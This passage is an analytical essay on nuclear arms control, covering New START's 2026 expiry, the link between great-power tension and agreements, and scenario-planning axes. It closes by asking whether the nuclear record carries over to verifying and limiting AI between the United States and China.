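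The two governments had already suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He accused NATO of trying to attack Russian nuclear facilities, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Ready to Honor New START Limits for a Year After Expiration* (2025). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* describes the suspension as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine. In both accounts, the suspension was a result of tension.

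Both countries nevertheless said they would keep to the numerical limits, so a treaty with inspections became something closer to the informal restraint that followed SALT II. According to *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START*, from Stanford University's CISAC, satellites could still check the limits of 700 and 800 fairly well but not the limit of 1,550 warheads, because they cannot count the warheads on a missile. The negotiators of 1972 had the same problem. American intelligence thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024, but had "high confidence" that there was no large-scale activity above the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

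### Putin's offer and Trump's refusal

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. Liang (2025), in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*, notes that Putin did not ask for a signed agreement or even an American announcement. He warned that the arrangement would fail if Washington upset the balance, for example by preparing to put missile interceptors in space. The offer did not include inspections.

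When Putin offered to extend New START's deployment limits by one year, Trump at first called it a good idea. By January 2026 he was telling *The New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires. We'll just do a better agreement" (Arms Control Today, *Trump on New START*, 2026). On 5 February, the day the treaty expired, he rejected the offer on social media and called for a "new, improved and modernized Treaty" (Antonov, Trevelyan and Landay, *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits*, 2026).

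DiNanno gave the official reasons in Geneva the next day. He expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and New START limited none of them. The treaty also left out Russia's thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons and its new types of long-range weapon. He listed Russian violations of other agreements and announced "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint".

Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, offered a less flattering explanation. He said that Washington wanted to be free to use its "return potential", meaning the stored warheads that it can put back on existing missiles and bombers (*Гатилов*, 2026, a report in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta). The two explanations are compatible, since DiNanno himself said that the United States could now expand its forces and pointed to its reserve capacity.

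The limits may have held for a while after the treaty expired. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within them as long as the United States did. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) adds that negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding, which Moscow confirmed but Washington did not. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) doubt that it meant much. Lewis argues that without inspections or an agreed definition of a deployed weapon, each side could do more or less what it liked.

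### How tense was 2026?

The argument that tension was low rests on the relationship between the two presidents. Trump and Putin met in Alaska in August 2025, their envoys were discussing the nuclear limits the week the treaty expired, and by November American allies were worried about how close the two men had become.

Almost all the other evidence suggests that tension was high when New START expired. Russia was in the fourth year of its full-scale war in Ukraine, American sanctions remained in place, and Trump had said that the United States would keep supplying weapons to NATO, whose members could pass them on to Ukraine. SALT I and the INF Treaty are classed as agreements made under lower tension because Europe was quiet when the leaders signed them. By the same test, 2026 was a year of high tension, and the expiry of New START was an ordinary failure between hostile states. The Federation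 of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* takes this view and attributes the expiry to years of growing mistrust.

The war explains why no successor was ready. American and Russian officials held three meetings on strategic stability early in Biden's presidency, but Washington broke off the talks after the invasion. Liang reports that Trump also said arms talks with Russia might have to wait until the war was over.

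But the war does not explain well why Trump turned down a one-year limit that Russia had proposed. In 2020, two years before the invasion, his first administration had already demanded that China join the talks. Most of DiNanno's objections would also still have applied after a peace agreement in Ukraine. New START belongs in the high-tension row by date, but the final American decision seems to have had more to do with China than with hostility towards Russia.

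China makes the labels even harder to apply, because Trump was getting on well with Xi too. The two leaders spoke by telephone the day before the treaty expired and were planning a summit. But Beijing was warning Washington that an arms sale to Taiwan could wreck the visit, and Chinese forces were growing quickly. A state can be on better terms with a rival's leader while becoming more afraid of the rival's weapons. Tension is measured here by wars, crises, sanctions and threats, which don't capture fear that grows more slowly.

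Later in the year it was Moscow that tied arms control to relations. The deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said that talks depended on whether Washington would really improve its relations with Russia, the Russian radio station Govorit Moskva reported in *Рябков сообщил о готовности России к диалогу с США по стратегической стабильности*. On 20 October he saw no basis for resuming them (RIA Novosti, *Рябков*, 2026). The same day Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the two countries needed to resume them. Three weeks earlier, Peskov had said that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Either Russian officials disagreed with each other, or the government wanted talks but hoped to get something in return for them.

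### Nuclear weapons at the Shenzhen summit

A month later Trump, Putin and Xi met for eighty minutes in Shenzhen. Their declaration, published in full by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The first three concern United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the powers of international courts. The fourth repeats the old formula that nobody can win a nuclear war and promises dialogue on nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons, but the declaration sets no arms limits and no steps towards them.

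Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the formula in 1985, two years before the INF Treaty. Five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated it in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. The formula is therefore a poor predictor of arms control or good relations.

Most precedents for the promised dialogue are discouraging. China, Russia and the United States have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results on arms control, according to the Arms Control Association. China and the United States held nuclear talks in November 2023, but China declined to continue them because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. Dialogue seems more fragile than some treaties. Russia kept sending notice of its missile launches throughout the war in Ukraine because an agreement obliged it to, whereas a government can cancel talks without penalty whenever it wants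 to show displeasure.

There were a few hints that China might be willing to negotiate. It has long refused to do so until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, but *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Today, 2026) observes that Xi's statement before the meeting did not repeat this condition. Trump told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they ask him to give up 2,000 of his. That is a specific demand, though a poor opening bid, since it would be more than half of the roughly 3,700 warheads in the American stockpile.

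It is too early to count Shenzhen as a failure. The SALT talks took two and a half years to produce an agreement, even though they started with working delegations and a subject. But the summit shows that three leaders on friendly terms can meet, put nuclear weapons on the agenda and reach only the lowest grade of coordination, while no treaty limits any of their arsenals.

### Domestic vetoes

Four causes recur in these failures, and they relate to tension in different ways. The first is domestic opposition. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 of 100 can block one. The table shows the votes on the main nuclear treaties and the party of the president who signed each.

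| Treaty | Year of vote | Signed by a | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | 1963 | Democrat | 80 | 19 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1969 | Democrat | 83 | 15 |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Republican | 88 | 2 |
| INF Treaty | 1988 | Republican | 93 | 5 |
| START I | 1992 | Republican | 93 | 6 |
| START II | 1996 | Republican | 87 | 4 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 1999 | Democrat | 48 | 51 |
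| Moscow Treaty | 2003 | Republican | 95 | 0 |
| New START | 2010 | Democrat | 71 | 26 |

Senate opposition to the treaties followed the president's party much more closely than relations with Moscow. Treaties signed by Republican presidents drew at most six votes against, while those signed by Democrats drew at least fifteen. New START had 26 opponents during Obama's "reset", when relations were friendly, and the INF Treaty had five when Soviet troops were only beginning to leave Afghanistan. Nine Senate votes are a small sample, and the treaties differed in other ways. But the pattern makes sense if Republican senators trust a president of their own party to be tough, while Democrats tend to support arms control whoever negotiates it.

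Presidents can sometimes win the votes they need by promising money. Perkovich explains that military leaders usually want funding for other weapons in return for their support. Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads, and the Senate approved New START with 71 votes, four more than it would have needed if every senator had voted. Perkovich thinks such deals have become harder as the parties have moved apart, and that a majority of elected officials might now reject anything that Russia or China would sign.

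Tension probably influences some votes, as it did in the Duma. But who holds the presidency and how many seats each party has depend largely on domestic politics, and a scenario author who knows only about great-power relations will miss them.

### Belief in a technical lead

Governments also give up arms limits when they expect to gain an advantage without them. The United States took this view of missile defence in 2001, and it may have been part of American thinking in 2026. A government can reason this way without being hostile to its rival, as long as it has some doubt that good relations will last.

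The belief has often turned out to be wrong. The American lead in missiles with multiple warheads lasted a few years. Miller and Arbatov put the American lead in accurate conventional cruise missiles at about thirty years, and note that the United States was ahead in hypersonic gliders in 2010 but behind by 2018. They find the same pattern on the Soviet side, where early success with missile interceptors encouraged the United States to put more warheads on its missiles.

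Experts disagree about whether the United States or Russia would gain from the end of New START. As with the ABM Treaty, the two governments can't both be right about who benefits. The United States has plenty of warheads in storage, but Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators in 2010, warned the Senate that Russia could quickly add warheads to its missiles if the treaty's limits ended.

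### A third power outside the deal

China's build-up creates a problem that better relations between Washington and Moscow cannot solve. Suppose the United States wants as many deployed warheads as Russia and China together, while Russia insists on as many as the United States. If U, R and C are the numbers of warheads each country deploys, these demands require U = R + C and R = U, which is possible only if C is zero.

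If Russia had 1,550 warheads and China had 600, the United States would want 2,150 to match them combined. Russia would then also want 2,150, the United States would want 2,750, and each round would add another 600. Both governments could ignore the difference when China had few warheads, but that will be much harder if China has 1,000 in 2030, as DiNanno expects. Perkovich writes that the United States feels it must be able to deter both rivals at once, and that advocates of a larger American force have no plausible plan for dissuading Russia and China from matching it.

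The United States may not need to match the combined Russian and Chinese total, because a force that can survive an attack and retaliate may deter two enemies as well as one, however many warheads they have. Even if it does need to match the total, China's arsenal was far too small in 2026 for one more year of limits to matter. Growing from 600 warheads to 1,000 by 2030 means adding about 100 a year. CISAC concluded that the balance would barely change by early 2027 and that a one-year extension was worth trying. So although China's build-up is a good reason to want a different treaty, it is a poor reason to refuse Putin's offer.

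China also refuses to join partly because it has only about 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each. By joining, it would be agreeing to stay behind, as the Soviet Union would have been in 1964. Warmer relations might make that less alarming to Beijing, but the forces would still be unequal.

### Loss of urgency

The last cause is different because calm relations can produce it. In the 1990s the chance of war between the great powers seemed close to zero, so governments turned their attention to terrorism, civil wars and the spread of nuclear weapons, and leaders spent less time on arms control. The 1927 Geneva naval conference may be an earlier example, since Britain and the United States did not expect to fight each other and could fail to agree without much risk.

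Gallagher argues that this decline was not inevitable. In her account, opponents of treaties worked to weaken the expertise and political support that arms control needs, and its supporters helped them by treating it as a technical matter. If she is right, domestic opposition was partly responsible for the loss of urgency. The two are hard to separate because a treaty that few voters care about is easier for opponents to defeat.

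Trump's "If it expires, it expires" sounds like the same indifference, but it came when the danger was widely thought to be growing. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said in early February that the risk of nuclear use was the highest in decades. Leaders can evidently lose interest in arms control without feeling safe. Where calm does cause the indifference, better relations make a treaty easier to negotiate but less likely to get a leader's attention. An author who assumes that coordination always rises as tension falls is counting only the first effect.

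## Counting cases, and how much independence two axes need

The United States left the ABM Treaty when relations with Russia were good, and both superpowers kept to most of SALT II when relations were bad. Cases like these prove that coordination can differ from what the state of relations would suggest. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because people who argue about arms control pick them for being surprising.

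### Why a list of treaties is not enough

Suppose two rivals spend 60 years in high tension and 20 in low tension. They sign three agreements in the tense years and six in the calm ones. They therefore sign an agreement in only 5 per cent of tense years, compared with 30 per cent of calm ones. Counting only the agreements would make tension look like a fairly weak obstacle, because a third of them come from tense years.

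Counting negotiations instead of years can mislead just as badly. Suppose the same rivals held talks in ten of the tense years and fifteen of the calm ones. Talks then succeeded in 30 per cent of those tense years and 40 per cent of those calm ones. Tension now seems to make little difference, because its main effect was to prevent talks from starting. A proper rate has to include the years without talks.

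Neither Egel and Vaynman nor Gray's supporters have supplied such a rate. *Cold War Tango*, a study of meetings between American and Soviet leaders, has a better design because its data set records when leaders sought a summit as well as when they held one. Leaders' time in office and job security affected whether they wanted a meeting more than strategic or economic concerns did. A similar record of arms control proposals, including those the other side ignored, would show whether tension stops governments from making proposals or from accepting them.

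### What a fair count would need

The natural unit for a count is one pair of rivals in one year. The analyst has to choose the pairs before looking at their treaties, because a list drawn from treaties leaves out rivals who never negotiated.

Each pair then needs a yearly grade for coordination, from none to a verified limit. Reaching an agreement and keeping it need separate entries, because tension might matter a great deal for one and very little for the other. New START was in force for fifteen years, so it would count as one success in reaching an agreement and fifteen yearly tests of whether it would last. Even a careful count would contain less evidence than its length suggests, because neighbouring years resemble each other, as in the thaw of 1987 to 1993, which would fill seven rows.

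The safest measures of tension exclude treaties. A yearly count of the superpower crises in CACI's data set, *U.S. and U.S.S.R. Crises, 1946-1976* (1984), for example, would be free of arms control, but it would treat all years without a crisis as equally calm. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2023) describes the same fault in measures of civil war. By those measures, the Democratic Republic of the Congo has been at peace since 1999, because the fighting there has stayed below the threshold for a civil war. In *Hot Under the Collar*, Terechshenko (2018) tries to get a finer scale of hostility by combining military disputes coded by experts with a more detailed set of events coded by software.

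Dispute data can also produce strange results. Crescenzi, Enterline and Long (2008), in *Bringing Cooperation Back In*, scored relations between pairs of states from 1965 to 2000. In their scores, hostility between the United States and Canada rose rapidly from about 1975, most likely because fishing disputes met the definition of a militarized dispute.

The Geopolitical Risk Index, created by the economists Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello, is less suitable for this purpose because it tracks the share of newspaper articles that discuss wars, terrorism and military threats anywhere in the world. For example, it jumped in September 2001, when Washington and Moscow were on unusually good terms.

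Vaynman's data set comes closest to allowing a fair count, but she built it to test the effect of political upheaval. No published study appears to have compared how often great-power rivals reach agreements of different depths in tense and calm years.

### Are conflict and cooperation opposites?

Political scientists have studied the broader question of whether conflict and cooperation of all kinds are two ends of one scale. Much of their evidence is event data, for which coders read newspapers and assign a category or score to each action that one government takes towards another. Azar (1984), in *Conflict and Peace Data Bank (COPDAB), 1948-1978*, scored events on a fifteen-point scale from most cooperative to most hostile. The World Event/Interaction Survey (WEIS) sorts them into 22 types instead.

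Many researchers then combine conflict and cooperation into one number. Goldstein (1992), in *A Conflict-Cooperation Scale for WEIS Events Data*, had a small panel of international relations scholars rate the types of event. On the resulting scale, a month with more cooperation than conflict gets a positive score. Pang, in *GDELT US-China Bilateral Events Database*, applies the scale to about 1.8 million events between the United States and China from 1979 to April 2026. Using a single score presupposes that conflict and cooperation belong on one axis, which is the question at issue. A month full of both threats and concessions can get the same score as a month when nothing happened.

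Other researchers score conflict and cooperation separately. Azar and Sloan (2006), in *Dimensions of Interaction, 1948-1973*, provide yearly summaries of each, and Faber (1991), in *Cooperation and conflict among nations*, treats the two as hidden traits inferred from several indicators. Rummel, in *The International Conflict Helix*, goes furthest and states that international conflict is "uncorrelated with cooperation". Reviewing this work, Crescenzi and colleagues write that the field never adequately resolved whether or how to combine the two.

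US–Soviet data give Rummel some support. A 1984 paper uses WEIS to count the two governments' actions toward each other each year from 1966 to 1983. The paper is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *[US-USSR] (1)*, a folder from the White House crisis staff. The table shows five of the eighteen years.

| Year | Hostile events | Cooperative events |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 107 | 196 |
| 1973 | 121 | 390 |
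| 1975 | 52 | 118 |
| 1980 | 227 | 92 |
| 1983 | 435 | 258 |

The correlation between the two counts is 0.18 over all eighteen years, or −0.07 without the extreme year of 1983. If conflict and cooperation were opposites, it would be close to −1. According to the paper, the two can rise together because governments in a crisis accuse and warn each other, but also meet and propose ways to bring it under control. In September 1983, when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, hostile events rose from 26 the month before to 117, and cooperative events rose from 24 to 39.

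Newspaper coverage may explain part of the pattern. The counts come from *The New York Times*, and if the paper covered the Soviet Union more in some years, both kinds of event would seem to increase together.

The bigger problem is that "cooperative events" are mostly talk, because WEIS counts comments, proposals and requests as cooperation. It recorded 29 cooperative events in May 1972, when Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I, and 75 in October 1973, when the superpowers were trying to contain a war in the Middle East. By this measure, the month of a dangerous crisis was more than twice as cooperative as the month of a treaty. The low correlation therefore shows that rivals talk in bad times, but not that they limit their weapons.

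### A small count, 1966 to 1983

The number of hostile events can still serve as a rough measure of tension. Nine of the eighteen years had 119 or fewer, and the other nine had 121 or more.

In this period Washington and Moscow signed three major agreements that limited nuclear weapons: the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, SALT I in 1972 and SALT II in 1979. In five other years they signed lesser agreements that banned nuclear weapons in orbit (1967) and on the seabed (1971), capped the size of underground nuclear explosions (1974 and 1976) and banned altering the environment as a method of war (1977). The table shows how many of these signing years fall in the calm half and the tense half.

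| Years counted | When tension is measured | Calm | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with major agreements | Year of signature | 3 | 0 |
| Three with major agreements | Year before | 1 | 2 |
| All eight | Year of signature | 6 | 2 |
| All eight | Year before | 4 | 4 |

Agreements are clearly associated with calm in the year they were signed, but the sample is tiny. If the three major agreements had been signed in random years, all three would have fallen in the calm half about one time in ten.

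The link disappears when hostile events are counted a year earlier. They fell from 146 in 1971 to 107 in 1972, and from 151 in 1978 to 103 in 1979. Relations may have improved first and made the treaties possible, or both governments may have avoided picking quarrels because a signing was near. Yearly totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The count also covers only what the two governments did to each other, so 1968 counts as a calm year even though Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia that August. It leaves out 1963 and the thaw of 1987 to 1993. Including the thaw would probably strengthen the link between calm and agreement.

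### Circular measures, reverse causation and delays

Part of the link in the small count is circular. The 1984 paper attributes the record hostility of 1983 partly to the breakdown of arms talks, so a failure of coordination helped raise the tension score. An analyst can correct for this by deleting every event connected with arms control and recalculating the score, which is tedious but simple.

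Deleting those events does not help if agreements themselves reduce tension. According to Crescenzi and colleagues, Goldmann considered two ways this could happen in *Cooperation and tension among great powers* (1980). Close ties between states might prevent conflict, or one state might take the other's cooperation as a signal and respond by becoming less hostile.

The evidence for either effect is thin. Crescenzi and colleagues measured cooperation by how often two states joined the same international organisations, which is a much smaller commitment than giving up missiles. Among neighbouring states and pairs that included a major power, more cooperation was associated with a slightly lower risk of a new military dispute. That result was barely statistically significant, and they didn't find it across all pairs of states.

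Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff, in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, come closer to arms control. They extended the COPDAB data to 1989 and asked what had changed Soviet behaviour towards the United States. Their monthly score, which subtracts hostile acts from cooperative ones, rose by about 35 points when Gorbachev took office in March 1985 and stayed higher. His unilateral arms initiatives, such as a moratorium on nuclear tests, had no detectable effect beyond that. They left out proposals made within formal arms talks, so the study doesn't test whether treaties improve relations. Their model fits almost as well if the change begins in December 1984, before Gorbachev took office, so the cause is hard to date even with monthly data.

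The Council on Foreign Relations' *Major Power Rivalry and the Management of Global Threats* also argues that past cooperation between great powers on global issues gives no reason to expect that working together will meaningfully lessen their tensions. Arms control might be different, because a treaty can remove the weapons that one side fears.

The direction of causation matters less to a scenario author than to a historian. If calm and agreement nearly always occur together, few futures are off-diagonal, whichever comes first. But an author needs to know the cause to advise a government on what it could change, or to apply the historical rate to a new technology, where the cause may be absent.

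Finally, the analyst has to choose a delay between tension and its effects, and the small count shows how much can depend on that choice. In Crescenzi and colleagues' model, the influence of past events fades at a speed the researcher sets. At the speed they chose, measured hostility between the United States and Russia declined only slowly after the Cold War, and they concede that this may misrepresent the relationship in the Yeltsin years. Reporting results for several delays is therefore worthwhile, because a link that appears at only one delay deserves little confidence.

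### What scenario planners ask of an axis

Peter Schwartz popularised the usual method for choosing axes in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). The planner lists the forces that could affect a decision, ranks them by importance and uncertainty, and builds the scenarios around the two or three that rank highest on both. The UK Government Office for Science teaches a similar procedure in its *Futures Toolkit*.

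Two important and uncertain factors can still be correlated, so planners usually also check that all four combinations are plausible. This requirement is much weaker than statistical independence. A pair of axes fails it only if one value of the first factor practically rules out a value of the second.

How strictly to apply the check depends on what the axes are for. Planners disagree about that, as van 't Klooster and van Asselt found when they observed practitioners for *Practising the scenario-axes technique* (2006). A good deal of correlation is tolerable when the axes only arrange finished scenarios on a page, but planners who derive scenarios from the axes have to be more careful, because an implausible combination will produce an implausible story.

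### How much a merged axis leaves out

Suppose the probability of high tension is 0.6, and the probability of an agreement is 0.2 if tension is high and 0.5 if it is low. These invented numbers determine the probability of each of the four worlds.

| | Agreement | No agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **High tension** | 12% | 48% |
| **Low tension** | 20% | 20% |

The total probability of agreement is 0.12 + 0.20, or 0.32. The usual measure of correlation between two yes-or-no factors is the phi coefficient, which compares how often they occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

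φ = (0.12 − 0.6 × 0.32) / √(0.6 × 0.4 × 0.32 × 0.68) ≈ −0.32

In this example, agreement is two and a half times as likely when tension is low as when it is high. But the two off-diagonal worlds, agreement under high tension and no agreement under low tension, have a combined probability of 32 per cent, and a single merged axis would leave them out. If tension and agreement were independent, with the same overall probabilities, that figure would be 46 per cent. The correlation therefore makes the worlds that require a second axis only about a third less likely.

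Phi squared is about 0.1, so tension accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in agreement. Someone who always predicted "no agreement" would be right 68 per cent of the time, and knowing the level of tension would not improve that rate.

The next table keeps the probability of high tension at 0.6 and makes the link weaker or stronger.

| Chance of agreement if tension is high | Chance of agreement if tension is low | Phi | Probability of the off-diagonal worlds |
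|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 32% | 0 | 46% |
| 20% | 50% | −0.32 | 32% |
| 10% | 70% | −0.62 | 18% |
| 5% | 90% | −0.85 | 7% |

The last row is the only one where merging the axes loses little, because low tension there nearly guarantees agreement and high tension nearly rules it out. Most social scientists would call a correlation of −0.62 strong, but at that correlation a merged axis would still omit almost a fifth of the possible futures.

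The period a scenario covers also affects the result, because rivals who seem unable to agree within one presidential term may well do so within three or four. If the original probabilities of 20 and 50 per cent apply to five years, the same yearly rates over fifteen years give 49 and 88 per cent, assuming that tension stays the same. The probability of agreement under high tension then rises from 12 to 29 per cent.

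### Keep, merge or weight?

The main argument for merging rivalry and coordination into one axis is that a two-by-two table has room for only two. If the level of tension already partly predicts whether states will coordinate, the author may learn more from a second axis that has little to do with tension, such as how easily each side can count the other's weapons. Readers also tend to assume that four boxes of equal size are equally likely. In the example, that would raise the apparent probability of agreement under high tension from 12 to 25 per cent and almost halve that of the most likely world.

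An author who uses tension and monitoring as the axes can treat coordination as an outcome, which it mostly is. But each combination of tension and monitoring then needs a single outcome, and the historical cases don't fit that pattern. For example, friendly governments that could easily count each other's ships still failed to agree at Geneva in 1927.

The best reason to keep correlated axes separate is that an unlikely world can still matter for a decision. Schelling, for example, wanted inspectors and equipment ready in case a crisis suddenly made rivals want arms control. Suppose these preparations cost 1 and are worth 20 if rivals reach agreement under high tension, but nothing otherwise. If the probability of such an agreement is 12 per cent, the preparations have an expected value of 2.4, more than twice their cost. An author who merged the axes would have no scenario in which the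 preparations were used.

As a compromise, an author can keep all four worlds but weight them unequally, stating roughly how likely each one is and giving more space to those that are more likely or more consequential. An author with room for only three scenarios can drop the least important world and still keep both axes.

Many scenario planners object to any weights, because readers who see probabilities may prepare only for the most likely world. The weights would also look more precise than the evidence allows, since nobody can tell from a few dozen treaties whether the chance of agreement under high tension is 20 or 30 per cent.

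Rough estimates can be good enough for choosing axes. If each of the two chances of agreement in the example could be wrong by ten percentage points in either direction, the off-diagonal worlds would have a combined probability of between 22 and 42 per cent. Even 22 per cent is too much to leave out by merging the axes.

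## Whether the record carries over to AI

The nuclear record applies to AI scenarios only if agreements on AI would succeed and fail for similar reasons. Nuclear agreements depended partly on the weapons themselves, especially on how easily a rival could count them. If AI is even harder to count than warheads, rivals might fail to limit it even when relations are good, and tension would matter less than it did for nuclear weapons.

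### The dual-use argument

Almost every weapon shares technology with some civilian product, so a government that agrees to limit a weapon has to make sure its rival isn't building it under a civilian label. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that how hard this is depends on two properties of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. A warship is easy to tell from a cargo ship because it has heavy armour and big guns, shipyards build it differently, and converting one into the other takes time. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Nuclear reactors have few uses, while drones have many, such as surveying crops and directing artillery.

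When a technology has low distinguishability, inspectors need to look more closely, and if it also has high integration, they learn more secrets by doing so. Inspectors checking that a civilian drone factory made no armed drones would also see how the country could build other military drones in wartime, and might pick up trade secrets.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreements with few or restricted inspections (warships, tanks, aircraft) |
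| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspections (nuclear material) | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements (cyber weapons, drones, spacecraft since 1970) |

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies this way. Some changed category over time, so there are 29 cases, five of which fall in the dead zone. The only agreement covering any of those five is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated on a huge scale.

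Rivals can sometimes control a weapon that is hard to distinguish from civilian technology, as they have with nuclear weapons. The plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspectors inside them. States accepted this because an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets for Moscow, but the secrets they had in mind were all nuclear. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

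The history of anti-satellite weapons helps to separate the effect of technology on arms control from the effect of political tension. Washington and Moscow signed SALT II in June 1979, but their talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979 produced no agreement. They signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, but anti-satellite talks between 1987 and 1989 also failed. Because the nuclear and anti-satellite talks took place at about the same time, the state of relations cannot easily explain why only the nuclear talks produced treaties.

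Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to changes in spacecraft during the 1970s. A vehicle that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the new American Space Shuttle as a banned weapon. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless.

In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much. It may have had other motives, since it was developing its own anti-satellite missile. But President Carter's officials, who did want a ban, had said privately in 1977 that verifying one would be extremely difficult.

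A technology can also become easier to control. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. By 1971 the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads, so analysts could easily tell them apart. This may be another reason, besides better satellites and more equal forces, that the freeze proposal failed in 1964 and SALT I succeeded.

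Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and conclude that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". A military model will probably look like a civilian one, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. Because armies and companies will use AI for so many purposes, that access could expose many other weapons and products. They suggest limiting how states use AI rather than what they build, although a violation would then become known only after it had done damage.

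This forecast goes beyond their evidence. Their 24 technologies are all weapons or vehicles that carry them. They left out components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only make other weapons work better, which is much of what they expect AI to do. Most of these would have been in the dead zone and had no agreements, but they say that states also had little to gain from limiting them. If states have more to gain from limiting AI, the prospects for an agreement may be somewhat better.

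### What could a treaty count?

A treaty on AI could limit several things, some much easier to monitor than others. Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Algorithms are the methods for training and running it.

| Possible object of a limit | Can a rival count it? | What would inspectors learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Mostly, from satellite images and electricity use | Locations and layout, and perhaps customers' data |
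| Specialised chips | Partly, from factory and sales records, but chips are easy to hide | Little from counting them, a lot from seeing what they compute |
| Model weights | No, because copies are cheap and leave no visible trace | The finished product, which they could steal |
| Algorithms | No | Research secrets that a rival could use immediately |

None of these shows whether the purpose is military, because the same data centre can serve both a bank and an army. One response is to limit all very large training runs, whatever their purpose. The Partial Test Ban similarly banned peaceful explosions in the atmosphere along with military ones. However, large civilian AI models are worth far more than peaceful nuclear explosions were.

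A limit on chips would also resemble the SALT I limit on launchers, because better algorithms would let each side do more with the same number of chips, just as extra warheads let each side do more with the same number of launchers. Suppose a treaty limits each side to 100,000 chips, and every year better algorithms double what a chip can do. After three years, each side could do what would have taken 800,000 chips at the start, without breaking the treaty. The negotiators could lower the cap each year to compensate, but they would have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, and each side would want to keep its best ones secret.

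Sensors in other countries can also pick up many nuclear tests, whereas a training run sends nothing comparable across a border.

### How quickly could a cheater gain?

A battleship took years to build, but a large training run may take only months. If inspectors visited a data centre once a month and had a 30 per cent chance of noticing a banned run on each visit, they would catch a four-month run 76 per cent of the time. If better methods shortened the run to one month, that would fall to 30 per cent. A state that stole a finished model would have no training run to detect.

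The gain from cheating is harder to estimate. When each superpower had thousands of warheads, a few hidden ones changed little, so both could tolerate imperfect inspections. A slightly better secret model might also change little. But if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow before anyone noticed, and governments would demand near certainty that nobody was cheating.

The balance between the two countries also matters. *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*, an AFP report in The Standard, describes China as set on narrowing the American lead. A freeze on AI would therefore keep China behind, as the 1964 proposal would have kept the Soviet Union behind. If Maurer is right about equal forces, limits should become easier to agree on as China catches up, whatever happens to relations between the two countries.

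### Who has to agree, and what do they fear?

During the Cold War, two governments owned almost all nuclear weapons. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has called the United States and China the "two AI superpowers", but private companies build many of the leading models and make some of the important decisions about them. The Standard reports, for example, that the American company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release to keep it from hackers. A treaty between governments would have to bind such companies, and companies cannot take back model weights they have already published.

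More actors make an agreement harder to enforce, but they can also give the two governments a shared aim. In May 2026 Bessent said Washington and Beijing would work "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The superpowers had a similar aim in the 1960s, when they agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the war in Vietnam. An agreement to keep models from third parties may therefore be less sensitive to tension between the two countries than limits on their own models would be.

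It is less clear whether the American and Chinese governments fear the same accident. American and Soviet leaders both knew that a nuclear war could destroy their countries. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi says it must develop under human control. But analysts quoted by AFP thought the two men shared concerns about autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and new biological weapons.

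Schelling's argument for cooperation between enemies depends on a shared danger. A government that fears losing control of its own AI has a reason to slow down if its rival does too. One that fears only falling behind its rival has a reason to speed up, and rising tension strengthens that reason.

### The case for the nuclear analogy

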